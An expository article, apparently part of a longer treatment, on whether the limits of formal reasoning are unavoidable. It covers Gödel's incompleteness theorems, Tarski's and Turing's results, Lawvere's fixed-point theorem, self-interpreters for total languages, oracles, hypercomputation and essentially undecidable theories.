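# Can the limits of formal reasoning be proved unavoidable?

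## The limits, and what it would mean to prove them necessary

Formal reasoning starts from explicitly stated axioms and proceeds by fixed rules, so that a machine can check every step. Between 1930 and 1955 logicians proved a series of theorems about what such reasoning cannot do. Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems are the best known. Related theorems by Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing and Martin Löb concern truth, computer programs, and what a system can prove about its own proofs. Popular accounts often summarise these results as showing that formal reasoning has unavoidable limits. Whether that is right depends on the meaning of "unavoidable", which has at least four readings here.

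The theorems came out of an attempt to show nearly the opposite. In 1921 the mathematician David Hilbert proposed to axiomatize all of mathematics and then prove that the axioms lead to no contradiction. He also assumed that the axioms of number theory would settle every question in their language, and he asked for a proof. According to Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'*, Gödel set out to contribute to the programme and found instead that this assumption was false. He announced the result at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and submitted the paper on 17 November. Three days later John von Neumann, who had been in the audience, wrote to him with a corollary that Gödel had already found, the unprovability of consistency.

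### The vocabulary

A theory is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a small theory whose language has symbols for zero, successor (S, "plus one"), addition and multiplication. Its seven axioms include x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). A proof in a theory is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule of logic. In Q, 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, so proving 1 + 1 = 2 means proving S0 + S0 = SS0. The axiom for x + Sy gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the axiom for x + 0 gives S0 + 0 = S0. Substituting the second equation into the first gives S0 + S0 = SS0.

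A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Q is consistent, since the natural numbers satisfy all its axioms. Adding the axiom 0 = S0 would make it inconsistent, because Q already has an axiom denying that zero is a successor. The enlarged theory proves every sentence of its language, as any inconsistent theory does.

A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation. Q is far from complete. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng, 2020) notes that Q cannot even prove that addition is associative. Q cannot refute this either, because associativity is true of the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic, or PA, easily fills this particular gap. It adds the principle of induction (if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers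 have it), which lets it prove associativity.

A theory is effectively axiomatized if a computer program can list its axioms. Q qualifies because it has only seven. PA has infinitely many, including an instance of induction for every formula of the language, but a program can still list them because recognising an instance is mechanical. The theory whose axioms are all the sentences true of the natural numbers is consistent and complete, but no program can list its axioms.

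A yes-or-no question, such as whether a number n is prime, is decidable if one program always halts with the right answer. A theory is decidable if one program can tell, for any sentence, whether the theory proves it. Listing a theory's theorems is weaker than deciding the theory. A program can list all the theorems of any effectively axiomatized theory, so every provable sentence eventually appears, but the fact that a sentence hasn't appeared yet never shows that it is unprovable. Some collections can be listed by a program but not decided by any program, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes this fact as the essence of the first incompleteness theorem, at a very abstract level. If an effectively axiomatized theory is complete, it is also decidable, because a program can list its theorems until either the sentence or its negation appears.

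### The classical theorems

The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, states that every consistent, effectively axiomatized theory that contains Q is incomplete. Gödel's 1931 version covered only a variant of the system of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and extensions of that variant, and it assumed ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no property A for which it refutes A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for every number, yet proves that some number has A. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. The proof also gives a mechanical way to write down, from a description of the theory, a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. The sentence states that every natural number has a certain property, and a program can check whether any given number has it.

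The second incompleteness theorem applies to theories that can express statements about proofs. Gödel assigned code numbers to sentences and proofs, so that statements about provability become statements about numbers. A provability predicate for a theory T is a formula Prov(x) that expresses "x is the code of a sentence provable in T". Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves no contradiction, usually written as the negation of Prov applied to the code of 0 = 1. The theorem states that a consistent, effectively axiomatized theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T). The standard proofs require somewhat more arithmetic than Q contains. A version for Q exists, but Q is so weak that logicians have disputed whether the sentence still expresses consistency there. Gödel only sketched the argument and announced a second paper that he never wrote. Zach reports that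 the first detailed proof appeared in a 1939 book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The theorem does not rule out all consistency proofs. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936, using an induction principle that PA cannot justify.

Turing's theorem states that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. This task was later named the halting problem. The result goes back to *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936), whose stated application was to Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, the request for a mechanical method that decides whether a given formula of logic is provable. Turing showed that no such method exists, and Alonzo Church independently reached the same conclusion that year.

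Tarski's theorem on truth, published in 1933, is that if T is a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, its language contains no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A of that language, T proves that True holds of the code of A exactly when A. Gödel had noticed this in 1930 while working toward his incompleteness theorems. Provability in arithmetic is definable in arithmetic but truth is not, so the two cannot coincide. If everything provable is true, some truths must therefore be unprovable. This argument gives a weak form of the first incompleteness theorem, though it does not produce a specific unprovable truth.

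Löb's theorem (1955) states that if a theory T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A. Even a sound theory therefore proves this implication only for the sentences it proves anyway, though one might have expected it to do so for every sentence. When A is 0 = 1, the implication amounts to Con(T), so the second incompleteness theorem is a special case.

### Proved conditionals

Each of the five theorems proves that something cannot be done under certain hypotheses. Nobody seriously disputes these results, so the remaining question is what we lose by giving up a hypothesis. The first incompleteness theorem shows how much the losses can differ. An inconsistent theory is complete but worthless, because it proves everything. The theory of all true arithmetical sentences is complete and consistent, but no program can list its axioms, so no one can use it to find anything out. Presburger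 arithmetic, which has addition without multiplication, is consistent, complete and effectively axiomatized, but it cannot state most of number theory. That limitation may be acceptable to someone who only needs linear constraints on whole numbers.

The question "Is the limit necessary?" is incomplete because it could mean at least four different things. A limit can be necessary in one sense and avoidable in another.

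Incompleteness alone does not show that a limit is unavoidable, because some incomplete theories can be repaired. If a non-redundant axiom is removed from a complete theory, the remainder is incomplete, and restoring the axiom makes it complete again. Q's failure to prove associativity is a similarly harmless gap. Gödel's theorem describes a gap that survives such repairs. Adding the unprovable sentence as an axiom lets the enlarged theory prove it, but that theory is still effectively axiomatized and still contains Q, so if it is consistent, there is a new sentence it can neither prove nor refute. The theorem is often misread as identifying a sentence that no theory can prove, when it shows only that every such theory leaves some sentence undecided.

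Logicians mark the difference with the word "essentially". A consistent theory is essentially undecidable if none of its consistent extensions in the same language is decidable, and Q has this property. Pure logic in the language of arithmetic is undecidable, by the theorem of Church and Turing, but not essentially undecidable, because adding the single axiom that all objects are equal makes every equation true, and deciding sentences is then easy. Cheng notes that for consistent, effectively axiomatized theories, essential undecidability is equivalent to essential incompleteness, which means that every consistent, effectively axiomatized extension in the same language is incomplete.

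*Is each hypothesis needed?* Sometimes a proof uses a hypothesis that the theorem does not need. Gödel assumed ω-consistency, and Rosser showed that consistency is enough. But Rosser had to construct a different sentence, because consistency alone is not enough for Gödel's original one. Cheng gives the exact condition under which Gödel's sentence is neither provable nor refutable in a theory T: T must remain consistent when Con(T) is added to it. This condition is much weaker than ω-consistency but stronger than the consistency of T. Other hypotheses, including consistency and effective axiomatization, cannot be dropped without allowing counterexamples, as the examples above show.

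*Does the limit survive a change of coding, of logic, or of the notion of computation?* The undecidability results do well on this test. In the 1930s Gödel, Church and Turing defined what a mechanical procedure can compute in quite different ways, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture the intuitive notion, and it justifies concluding that no method can solve a problem if no Turing machine can. The first incompleteness theorem holds for intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle, as well as for classical logic. The details of the coding hardly matter as long as a program can translate in both directions. Andrzej Grzegorczyk even proved incompleteness for a theory of strings of symbols without coding anything into arithmetic.

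The second incompleteness theorem is more sensitive to how provability and consistency are expressed. Rosser's proof used a modified provability predicate, roughly "there is a proof of x, and no proof of the negation of x has a smaller code number". If the theory is consistent, this predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. However, the theory can prove the consistency statement built from Rosser's predicate, while it cannot prove the one built from the ordinary predicate. Cheng lists five choices that the outcome depends on: the provability predicate, the formula that expresses consistency, the base theory, the numbering, and the formula that describes the axioms. Anyone who calls the unprovability of consistency necessary therefore has to say which formulas genuinely express consistency, and that is partly a philosophical question.

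PA can prove a conditional form of its own limit. Gödel's argument that his sentence is unprovable is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves the statement "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Gödel's sentence". An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof in PA that even one sentence is unprovable in PA would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, so PA cannot prove unconditionally that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA.

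### "Sufficiently expressive"

Informal statements of the theorems usually say that they apply to any "sufficiently expressive" or "sufficiently strong" system, which suggests a threshold that logicians could state exactly. For the first incompleteness theorem, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a precise reading, which is that the theory contains Q or interprets it. An interpretation is a translation of one theory's language into another's under which the second theory proves the translated axioms of the first. Set theory has no symbols for numbers, but certain sets can represent them, so set theory interprets Q and the theorem applies to it.

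This reading is exact, but it gives only a sufficient condition. Q is not the weakest theory with the property, although it can look like a natural boundary because removing any one of its seven axioms leaves a theory with a complete, decidable extension. A weaker theory called R, also from the 1950s, has the property too. R consists of infinitely many particular facts (such as 2 + 3 = 5, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 ≠ 3) and some axioms about which numbers lie below a given one. It contains no general law of addition. Q interprets R, but R does not interpret Q. The first incompleteness theorem also holds for some theories below R.

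One natural way to compare theories is by Turing reducibility. A theory is Turing reducible to another if a program that could look up the theorems of the second could decide the theorems of the first. Cheng proved that no theory is minimal by this measure among those for which the first incompleteness theorem holds. For each such theory, there is another whose theorems are strictly easier to decide. The question is harder if theories are compared by interpretation. Cheng left it open in 2020 but conjectured that there is no minimal theory in that case either.

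The required strength also depends on the theorem. Every consistent, effectively axiomatized theory that interprets R is incomplete, but the second incompleteness theorem does not hold for all such theories. Cheng cites a weak set theory, due to Fedor Pakhomov, that interprets R and proves its own standard consistency statement. A theory's vocabulary does not determine whether it is incomplete either. The theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication has the same vocabulary as arithmetic, but it is complete and decidable because no formula in it defines the natural numbers among the reals.

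Applying one of these theorems to a particular system therefore requires replacing "sufficiently expressive" with checkable hypotheses. A theory is incomplete if it is consistent, interprets R, and has axioms that a program can list. To show that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, one needs the theory to contain more arithmetic, and one must also specify which formula is meant to express provability.

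## Why undecidability follows from self-application, and what the proof assumes

The proof of Turing's theorem is the easiest to examine because it is only a few lines long, and most of the other proofs follow its pattern. It starts with a general-purpose programming language whose programs are numbered. Each program takes a natural number as input and either halts or runs forever. A program's number serves as its code, so a program can take any program's code as input, including its own. The table shows what four simple programs do on the inputs 0 to 3. Program 0 halts at once, program 1 loops forever, program 2 halts only on even inputs, and program 3 halts only on inputs below 3.

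| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **halts** | halts | halts | halts |
| Program 1 | runs forever | **runs forever** | runs forever | runs forever |
| Program 2 | halts | runs forever | **halts** | runs forever |
| Program 3 | halts | halts | halts | **runs forever** |
| Reversed diagonal | runs forever | halts | runs forever | halts |

The bold entries show what each program does when run on its own code. The last row flips each one, so it differs from row 0 at input 0, from row 1 at input 1, and so on for every program in the infinite list. Therefore, no program can have this last row.

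Now suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. Given e and x, it always halts, with output 1 if program e halts on input x and output 0 if it does not. A programmer could then use H to write a program D that does the following on input n:

1. Compute H(n, n).
2. If the result is 0, halt.
3. If the result is 1, enter an endless loop.

D halts on n exactly when program n runs forever on n, so D has the reversed row. But D is a program, so it has a code d. If H(d, d) is 1, then D runs forever on d, although 1 means that it halts. If H(d, d) is 0, then D halts on d, although 0 means that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

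The proof assumes that programs have codes, which other programs can take as input. It assumes that D can use its input twice, as a program and as that program's input, and that D can call H and reverse the outcome. It also assumes that H always returns an answer. Textbooks usually add a universal program, which can run any program on any input. The contradiction does not strictly depend on one, because D calls only H, but some of the consequences below do.

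A universal program can partly solve the halting problem by running program e on input x and outputting 1 if the run ends. This output is always correct, but the program gives no answer if e runs forever on x. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, therefore attributes the contradiction to requiring a decider that always answers, not to the universal program.

Real computers have finite memory, so a larger machine could decide whether one of them halts. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2ⁿ possible states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either halted or repeated a state, and if it has repeated a state, it will loop forever. This doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem, because the decider is outside the class of machines whose halting it decides. The method is also of little practical use, since even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more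 than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Rice's theorem and incompleteness

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to other properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning the inputs on which it halts and its outputs for those inputs. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide which ones have it.

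The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. We can assume that programs that never halt on any input lack the property, since if they have it, we can use the opposite property instead. Let s be a program that has the property. Given e and x, we write a new program that, on any input z, first runs program e on x, discards the result, and then runs s on z. If e halts on x, the new program behaves exactly like s and has the property. If e runs forever on x, the new program never halts on any input and lacks the property. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore decide whether e halts on x. Higuchi works through the case in which the property is "always outputs zero".

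The theorem rules out a single method that gives the correct answer for every program, so practical program checkers sometimes give no verdict or a wrong one. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. It also does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain character, or the question of whether a program halts within a thousand steps.

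Incompleteness follows from undecidability. Let T be an effectively axiomatized theory that can express "program e halts on input x" and proves no false sentence of this form and no false negation of one. If T were complete, it would also be decidable, and a program could decide halting by checking whether T proves the sentence. Halting is undecidable, so T is incomplete. If T contains Q, it proves every true sentence of this form, because a proof in T can reproduce the program's finite run. So some program runs forever on some input, but T does not prove that it does.

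That argument assumes that T is right about halting, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) gives a computational version of Rosser's proof that assumes only consistency. The proof uses a program X that takes the code of a program f and searches through all proofs in T. If X finds a proof that f does not output 1 on its own code, it outputs 1. If X finds a proof that f does output 1 on its own code, it outputs 0. R is the sentence "X does not output 1 on its own code".

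Suppose T proves or refutes R, and consider the first proof or refutation that the search finds. If it is a proof, X outputs 1 on its own code. T can prove the result of any finished computation, so it also proves that X outputs 1, which contradicts R. If it is a refutation, X outputs 0, and T proves this too, which contradicts the refutation. A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes R. Removing the instruction to output 0 turns R into Gödel's original sentence.

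The step about finished computations uses arithmetic. Oberhoff shows that Q can carry out this step for every computable function by building these functions from a few basic operations, including addition, multiplication and a search for the least number that passes a test, and checking that Q can derive the correct output each time.

### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere isolated the step that these arguments share with Cantor's theorem on infinite sets. Let A and B be sets, and let E be a table of elements of B, with one row and one column for each element of A. Row a is then a function from A to B that takes each x to E(a, x), the entry in column x. The set version of Lawvere's theorem is that if every function from A to B is a row of E, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, a value b with g(b) = b.

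To prove it, take any g and define h(x) = g(E(x, x)). By hypothesis h is one of the rows, say row a, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The limitative theorems use the contrapositive. If g has no fixed point, then h is missing from the table.

For Cantor's theorem, suppose that a function q assigns a subset of A to each element of A. Let E(a, x) be 1 if x belongs to q(a) and 0 otherwise, and let g swap 0 and 1. The missing row describes the set of all x that do not belong to q(x), so q does not assign this set to any element. Since this holds for every q, a set always has more subsets than elements.

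For Turing's theorem, the rows are programs, the columns are inputs, and g swaps "halts" and "runs forever". The missing row is the diagonal of the table above with every entry swapped. If a halting decider existed, a program could use it to produce that row, so no halting decider exists.

For Tarski's theorem, the rows are arithmetical formulas with one free variable, and E(a, x) is the truth value of formula a for the number x. Negation has no fixed point, so no formula is true of exactly those numbers x for which formula x is false of x. If some arithmetical formula defined arithmetical truth, another could express this condition, so arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

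Lawvere's theorem supplies only the last step of these proofs. Applying it to logic also requires showing that formulas have codes and that arithmetic can describe the substitution of a number into a formula. Higuchi adds that choosing a new g is not enough to prove the second incompleteness theorem, which also requires further facts about provability.

Self-application alone does not lead to contradiction. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem states that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves the same before and after the transformation. It follows that a program can print its own code. Arithmetic has an analogous result called the diagonal lemma. For any formula α(y), it supplies a sentence G, called a fixed point of α, such that the theory proves "G if and only if α holds of the code of G". To construct G, let β(v) state that α holds of the code obtained by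 substituting the number v into the formula whose code is v, and then substitute the code of β into β. The result is contradictory only for certain choices of α, such as "is not true".

Higuchi also describes a setting in which the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem holds without contradiction. For ordinary sets, it holds only in the trivial case where B has a single element. The objects in Higuchi's setting are sets of natural numbers, and each set also serves as a list of instructions for transforming sets. In Higuchi's coding, 14 means "always output 4" and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". A transformation has such a list if each number it outputs depends on only finitely many elements of the input and stays in the output as the input grows. All these transformations have fixed points. Taking the complement of a set has no fixed point, but it is not one of these transformations,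 because adding an element to the input removes one from the output. Full self-application is possible here because the setting excludes reversing operations of this kind.

In *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, Roberts (2021) examined which other assumptions Lawvere's proof needs. Lawvere stated the theorem for mathematical settings in which one can form pairs, recover either component of a pair, and treat functions as objects. He noticed that functions need not be objects. Roberts found that recovering components is also unnecessary, as is the ability to regroup nested pairs. It is enough for the single function h to be a row, rather than every function. The proof then needs only a way to pair things and a way to copy them, which takes x to the pair (x, x).

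An example from Roberts shows that this is a real gain. Consider countably infinite sets, and allow only functions that take each value finitely many times. This excludes the function that takes a pair to its first component, because infinitely many pairs share a first component. Yet if F(a, x) is an allowed function with natural numbers as values, then F(a, a) + 1 is also an allowed function of a, and it differs from every row of F. In logical terms, the argument works without the rule that lets one discard a premise, but it still uses the rule that lets one use a premise twice. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a formalism without copying, though such a formalism could still be subject to the same limit for another reason.

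### Languages in which every program halts

Another way to avoid the halting problem is to use a total language, in which every program halts. Several exist, including Gödel's System T, which replaces unrestricted loops with a controlled form of recursion.

Every program in System T halts, so the language omits some computable functions, including its own interpreter. Suppose System T had a program run(e, x) that outputs whatever program e outputs on x. Then run(x, x) + 1 would also be a program in System T. Call its code p. Given p as input, this program would have to output one more than its own output, which is impossible. In a general-purpose language the same definition causes no contradiction, because the program runs forever on its own code. An interpreter for System T exists and always halts, but programmers have to write it in a stronger language. System T computes exactly the functions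 that PA can prove to be defined everywhere, so PA cannot prove that this interpreter always halts.

Moving to a stronger total language leaves out a new function. If a program can recognise and run the programs of a total language, the same argument produces a computable function that is defined everywhere but missing from that language.

Some questions about programs are undecidable even in total languages, where every program halts. Given an ordinary program e and an input x, it is easy to write a total program that takes a number n, runs e on x for n steps, and outputs 1 if e has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program outputs 0 for every n exactly when e never halts on x. Since no method can decide whether an ordinary program halts, no method can decide which programs in a language like System T always output 0.

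In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) constructed a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a typed language in which every program halts. Computer scientists had long taken the argument about run(x, x) + 1 to show that no total language could have a self-interpreter. A type describes what kind of thing an expression is, such as a number or a function from numbers to numbers, and the language rejects programs whose types do not fit together.

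The old argument assumed that all codes have one type, such as the natural numbers, so that any program can take any code as input. In Brown and Palsberg's system, the type of a code depends on the type of the program it represents. To apply a program to its own code, that code would have to be of the type the program accepts. The type checker may reject such an application, so the proof no longer works.

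How much this result shows depends on the definition of a self-interpreter. Ding and Zhang explain in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (2024) that Brown and Palsberg required a translation from programs to representations, and a program in the same language that recovers the original program from its representation. Different programs must have different representations, and each representation must be in normal form, meaning that no computation steps remain. These conditions exclude the obvious tricks of representing a program by itself or by its normal form.

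In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), Andrej Bauer observed that the conditions still admit self-interpreters for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He built one for System T and admitted that it abused the definition. The conditions are weak enough that a program could be represented by a pair of its code number and its normal form. The number distinguishes different programs, and the interpreter only has to return the second component (if returning a program with the same normal form is good enough). Brown and Palsberg's construction has a structure that such tricks lack, and Bauer asked for a definition that would capture the difference. A reader pointed out under the post that the conventional belief is correct when codes are natural numbers, and that Bauer's note proves it for that case.

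Ding and Zhang recovered the impossibility by changing the definition in the opposite direction. Real interpreters receive programs as text and check the types themselves, so Ding and Zhang gave all codes one type, including the codes of ill-typed programs, and required the interpreter to return either the code of the program's normal form or an error value. They also assumed an operation that combines a program's code with an input. A program applied to its own code is then always legal as data. They derived a contradiction from this, because the diagonal program would have a normal form that contains its own code. Ordinary numberings rule that out, since an expression's code is larger than any number written inside it.

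Some of the remaining disagreement concerns what an interpreter should return. A self-recognizer recovers a program from its code, while a self-evaluator converts a program's code into the code of its result. Verkleij (2021) argues in the master's thesis *A Study In Meta* that a language in which every program halts can also have a self-evaluator. Ding and Zhang's result does not contradict this, since they assume untyped codes. The impossibility therefore holds for interpreters that treat programs as plain text or numbers, but not for every kind of interpreter.

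### Machines with an oracle

No ordinary program solves the halting problem, but one can ask what would happen if a machine were given the answers. In 1939 Turing described machines with an oracle, a component that answers any question from some fixed set in a single step. He did not propose a way to build one.

With an oracle for halting, one could find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by writing a program that searches for a counterexample and looking up whether it halts. The same method would show whether PA proves a given sentence, or whether PA is consistent.

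But programs that use the oracle also have codes, and they can call one another and reverse outputs. Suppose one of them, H′, decided whether any such program halts on a given input. A program D′ could then compute H′(n, n) and halt exactly when the answer is no, and running D′ on its own code would give the same contradiction as before. The original oracle decides halting only for programs that do not use it. A second oracle could decide halting for programs that use the first, but programs that use the second would have a halting problem that none of them could solve, and the sequence never ends.

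Incompleteness also extends, under different hypotheses, to theories that only an oracle machine could list. Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, classifies theories by the complexity of the formula that defines their theorems. A Σ₁ formula states that some number passes a mechanical test, and such formulas define exactly the collections that a program can list. A Σ₂ formula states that there is a number x for which every number y passes a mechanical test, and each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "every". A Πₙ formula has the same form but starts with "every". Salehi proves that if a theory T extends PA, proves only true sentences and has its theorems defined by a Σₙ formula, then T fails to prove some true Πₙ sentence.

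The proof uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence that is true exactly when T does not prove it. If the sentence were false, T would prove a false sentence. It must therefore be true and unprovable in T. The case n = 1 is a version of Gödel's first theorem. The result for all n together implies Tarski's theorem, because a definition of arithmetical truth would give a true and complete theory at some level.

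Salehi's theorem assumes that T proves only truths. With a halting oracle, a program can build a complete and consistent extension of PA, provided that PA is consistent. It goes through all the sentences in order and adds each one unless that would produce a contradiction, in which case it adds the negation. By Salehi's theorem, the resulting theory must prove some false sentences, so a halting oracle would remove incompleteness if we require only consistency, but not if we require truth. A program without an oracle can approach the same theory if it may revise each guess finitely many times.

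### The Church–Turing thesis as a premise

Without the Church–Turing thesis, Turing's theorem shows only that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. Oberhoff notes that the thesis's status is still disputed, including whether it is a definition or a law of nature. The thesis is also more than one claim, because what a person can calculate by following rules could differ from what a physical device can compute.

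Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued for the Church–Turing thesis in 2008 by deriving it from axioms about step-by-step algorithms. Under these axioms, an algorithm moves through a sequence of discrete states. Each state consists of objects and operations on them, and the algorithm's behaviour does not depend on what the objects are made of. Each step depends on only a fixed, finite number of the values in the state. The starting state contains only the input and elementary operations that everyone accepts as computable. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved that a Turing machine can compute any numerical function that such an algorithm computes.

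The proof still needs a premise, since someone who doubts the thesis can doubt an axiom. The axiom about the starting state is needed to rule out algorithms with a built-in halting oracle, which satisfy the other axioms. But each axiom is easier to judge on its own than the thesis is as a whole.

In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, analysed what discrete, deterministic machines can compute, including those with many parts working at once. His principles for such machines include a lower limit on the size of their parts and an upper limit on the speed at which one part can affect another. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute the successive states of any device that satisfies the principles. He also showed that weakening them in almost any way allows imaginary devices that could calculate every function on the natural numbers. The result therefore depends on physical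 assumptions, and it does not cover analogue devices.

Proposals for computation beyond Turing machines usually involve completing infinitely many steps. The best-developed ones use general relativity, in which the time between events depends on the path a clock takes. In certain solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a machine can run for an infinite time on one path, while an observer on another path takes only a finite time to reach a point that can receive signals from anywhere on the machine's path. The machine runs program e on x and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer who reaches that point without having received a signal knows that the program runs forever. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using a rotating black hole, with the machine outside and the observer falling in.

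The objections are physical. John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that the later the machine sends its signal, the more energy the signal has on arrival. This energy has no upper bound, so the signal could destroy the observer. The relevant region inside a rotating black hole also appears to be unstable, because radiation that falls in would build up there, and Roger Penrose has conjectured that realistic spacetimes contain no such regions. The machine would need unlimited memory and energy and would have to run forever without error, but the black hole is expected to evaporate. Defenders have replied to some of these points (for instance, the machine needs to send at most one signal), but nobody has shown that the scheme is possible in our universe.

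None of these objections is a theorem of logic, so the claim that no physical process can solve the halting problem is less secure than Turing's theorem, even if there is no good evidence against it. A device that solved the halting problem would still not end undecidability. Mark Hogarth described spacetimes in which a suitable arrangement of machines could decide every sentence of arithmetic, but if the programs for that arrangement had codes and could reverse one another's outputs, none of them could solve the halting problem for those programs.

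## Theories that stay incomplete however they are extended

Since halting is undecidable, an effectively axiomatized theory that proves only true statements about halting must leave some question about it open. A stronger theory might still be complete, unless the original theory is essentially undecidable, meaning that no consistent extension in the same language is decidable. For effectively axiomatized theories, this is equivalent to essential incompleteness, which means that no consistent, effectively axiomatized extension in the same language is complete.

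The search argument from the beginning proves one half of the equivalence. A complete, effectively axiomatized theory is decidable, so an essentially undecidable theory has no consistent extension that is both complete and effectively axiomatized.

For the other half, suppose that T has a consistent, decidable extension S. A program can complete S by adding each sentence in turn or, if that would produce a contradiction, its negation. The same procedure completed PA with the help of a halting oracle, but no oracle is needed here. S together with A proves B exactly when S alone proves "if A, then B", so the program can use the decidability of S to check whether each addition would produce a contradiction. The result is consistent, complete and effectively axiomatized, so T is not essentially incomplete.

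### Inseparable sets

To prove that a theory is essentially undecidable, one must show that all of its infinitely many consistent extensions are undecidable. A pair of recursively inseparable sets makes it possible to do this in a single argument. Two disjoint sets of numbers, each of which a program can list, are recursively inseparable if no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other.

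For example, let A contain the codes of all programs that output 0 on their own code, and let B contain the codes of those that output 1. Suppose a decidable set X contains all of A and nothing of B. Then some program p outputs 1 on the members of X and 0 on all other numbers. If the code of p is in X, p outputs 1 on it, so the code is in B and cannot be in X. If the code is not in X, p outputs 0 on it, so the code is in A and must be in X. Both cases are contradictory, so no such X exists, which means that A and B are recursively inseparable.

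Let T be a consistent theory that refutes 0 = 1 and represents every computable function, including those undefined for some inputs. T represents a function f if there is a formula φ(x, y) such that, whenever f(n) = m, T proves that m is the only y for which φ(n, y) holds. There is no condition on φ(n, y) when f(n) is undefined.

Let f(n) be the output of program n on its own code, and let φ represent f in T. If n is in A, T proves φ(n, 0). If n is in B, T proves that 1 is the only value of f(n), so it refutes φ(n, 0). Every extension S of T keeps these proofs and refutations. If S were consistent and decidable, the numbers n for which S proves φ(n, 0) would form a decidable set that contains all of A and none of B. No such set exists, so every consistent extension of T is undecidable, which means that T is essentially undecidable.

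Q represents every computable function, so it is essentially undecidable. The argument does not assume that an extension's theorems are true, so it also covers consistent extensions of Q that prove falsehoods.

### One sentence for many theories

Each consistent, effectively axiomatized extension of Q leaves some sentence undecided, but the sentence might differ between extensions. Andrzej Mostowski proved a stronger result in 1961. As Cheng states it, if a program can list a sequence of consistent theories that extend Q, then a single sentence is neither provable nor refutable in any of them.

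The computational version of Rosser's proof adapts to this case. Its program X now searches the proofs of all the theories in the sequence, instead of just one, alternating among them so that it reaches every theory. R is again the sentence "X does not output 1 on its own code".

Suppose some theory in the sequence proves or refutes R. Then when X runs on its own code, its search succeeds, first in some theory T. X outputs 1 if it found a proof of R and 0 if it found a refutation. Because T contains Q, T proves what X outputs, which contradicts the proof or refutation X found, as before. T would then be inconsistent, but every theory in the sequence is consistent.

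The theories may contradict one another. If PA is consistent, the sequence could contain both PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom and PA with the negation of Con(PA), and both would leave R undecided. But the sequence cannot contain every consistent theory formed by adding one axiom to Q, because Q with R as an extra axiom is such a theory and proves R. Therefore, no program can list exactly the sentences consistent with Q.

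### Carrying the limit to other theories

Many theories are not about numbers, and showing that each one represents every computable function would be tedious. Tarski, Mostowski and Raphael Robinson gave a shortcut in *Undecidable Theories* (1953) by proving that a consistent theory is essentially undecidable if it interprets an essentially undecidable theory.

An interpretation of U in V uses one formula of V's language to pick out the objects that play the part of U's objects, and another formula for each symbol of U. Translating a sentence means replacing its symbols with their formulas and restricting "every" and "some" to the chosen objects. *There Are No Minimal Essentially Undecidable Theories* (Pakhomov, Murwanashyaka and Visser, 2022) gives a short proof that if U has no consistent, decidable extension, then neither does V. Suppose V had such an extension, W, and collect all sentences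 of U's language whose translations W proves. The collection contains every theorem of U, and it is consistent because W is. A program can decide whether a sentence belongs to it by translating the sentence and checking whether W proves the result. The collection would then be a consistent, decidable extension of U, contradicting the assumption that U has none.

The proof requires a translation that a program can carry out. If U has finitely many symbols, any translation meets this requirement, because a finite list of formulas determines it. Cheng (2021), in *Finding the Limit of Incompleteness II*, notes that the theorem fails for languages with infinitely many symbols.

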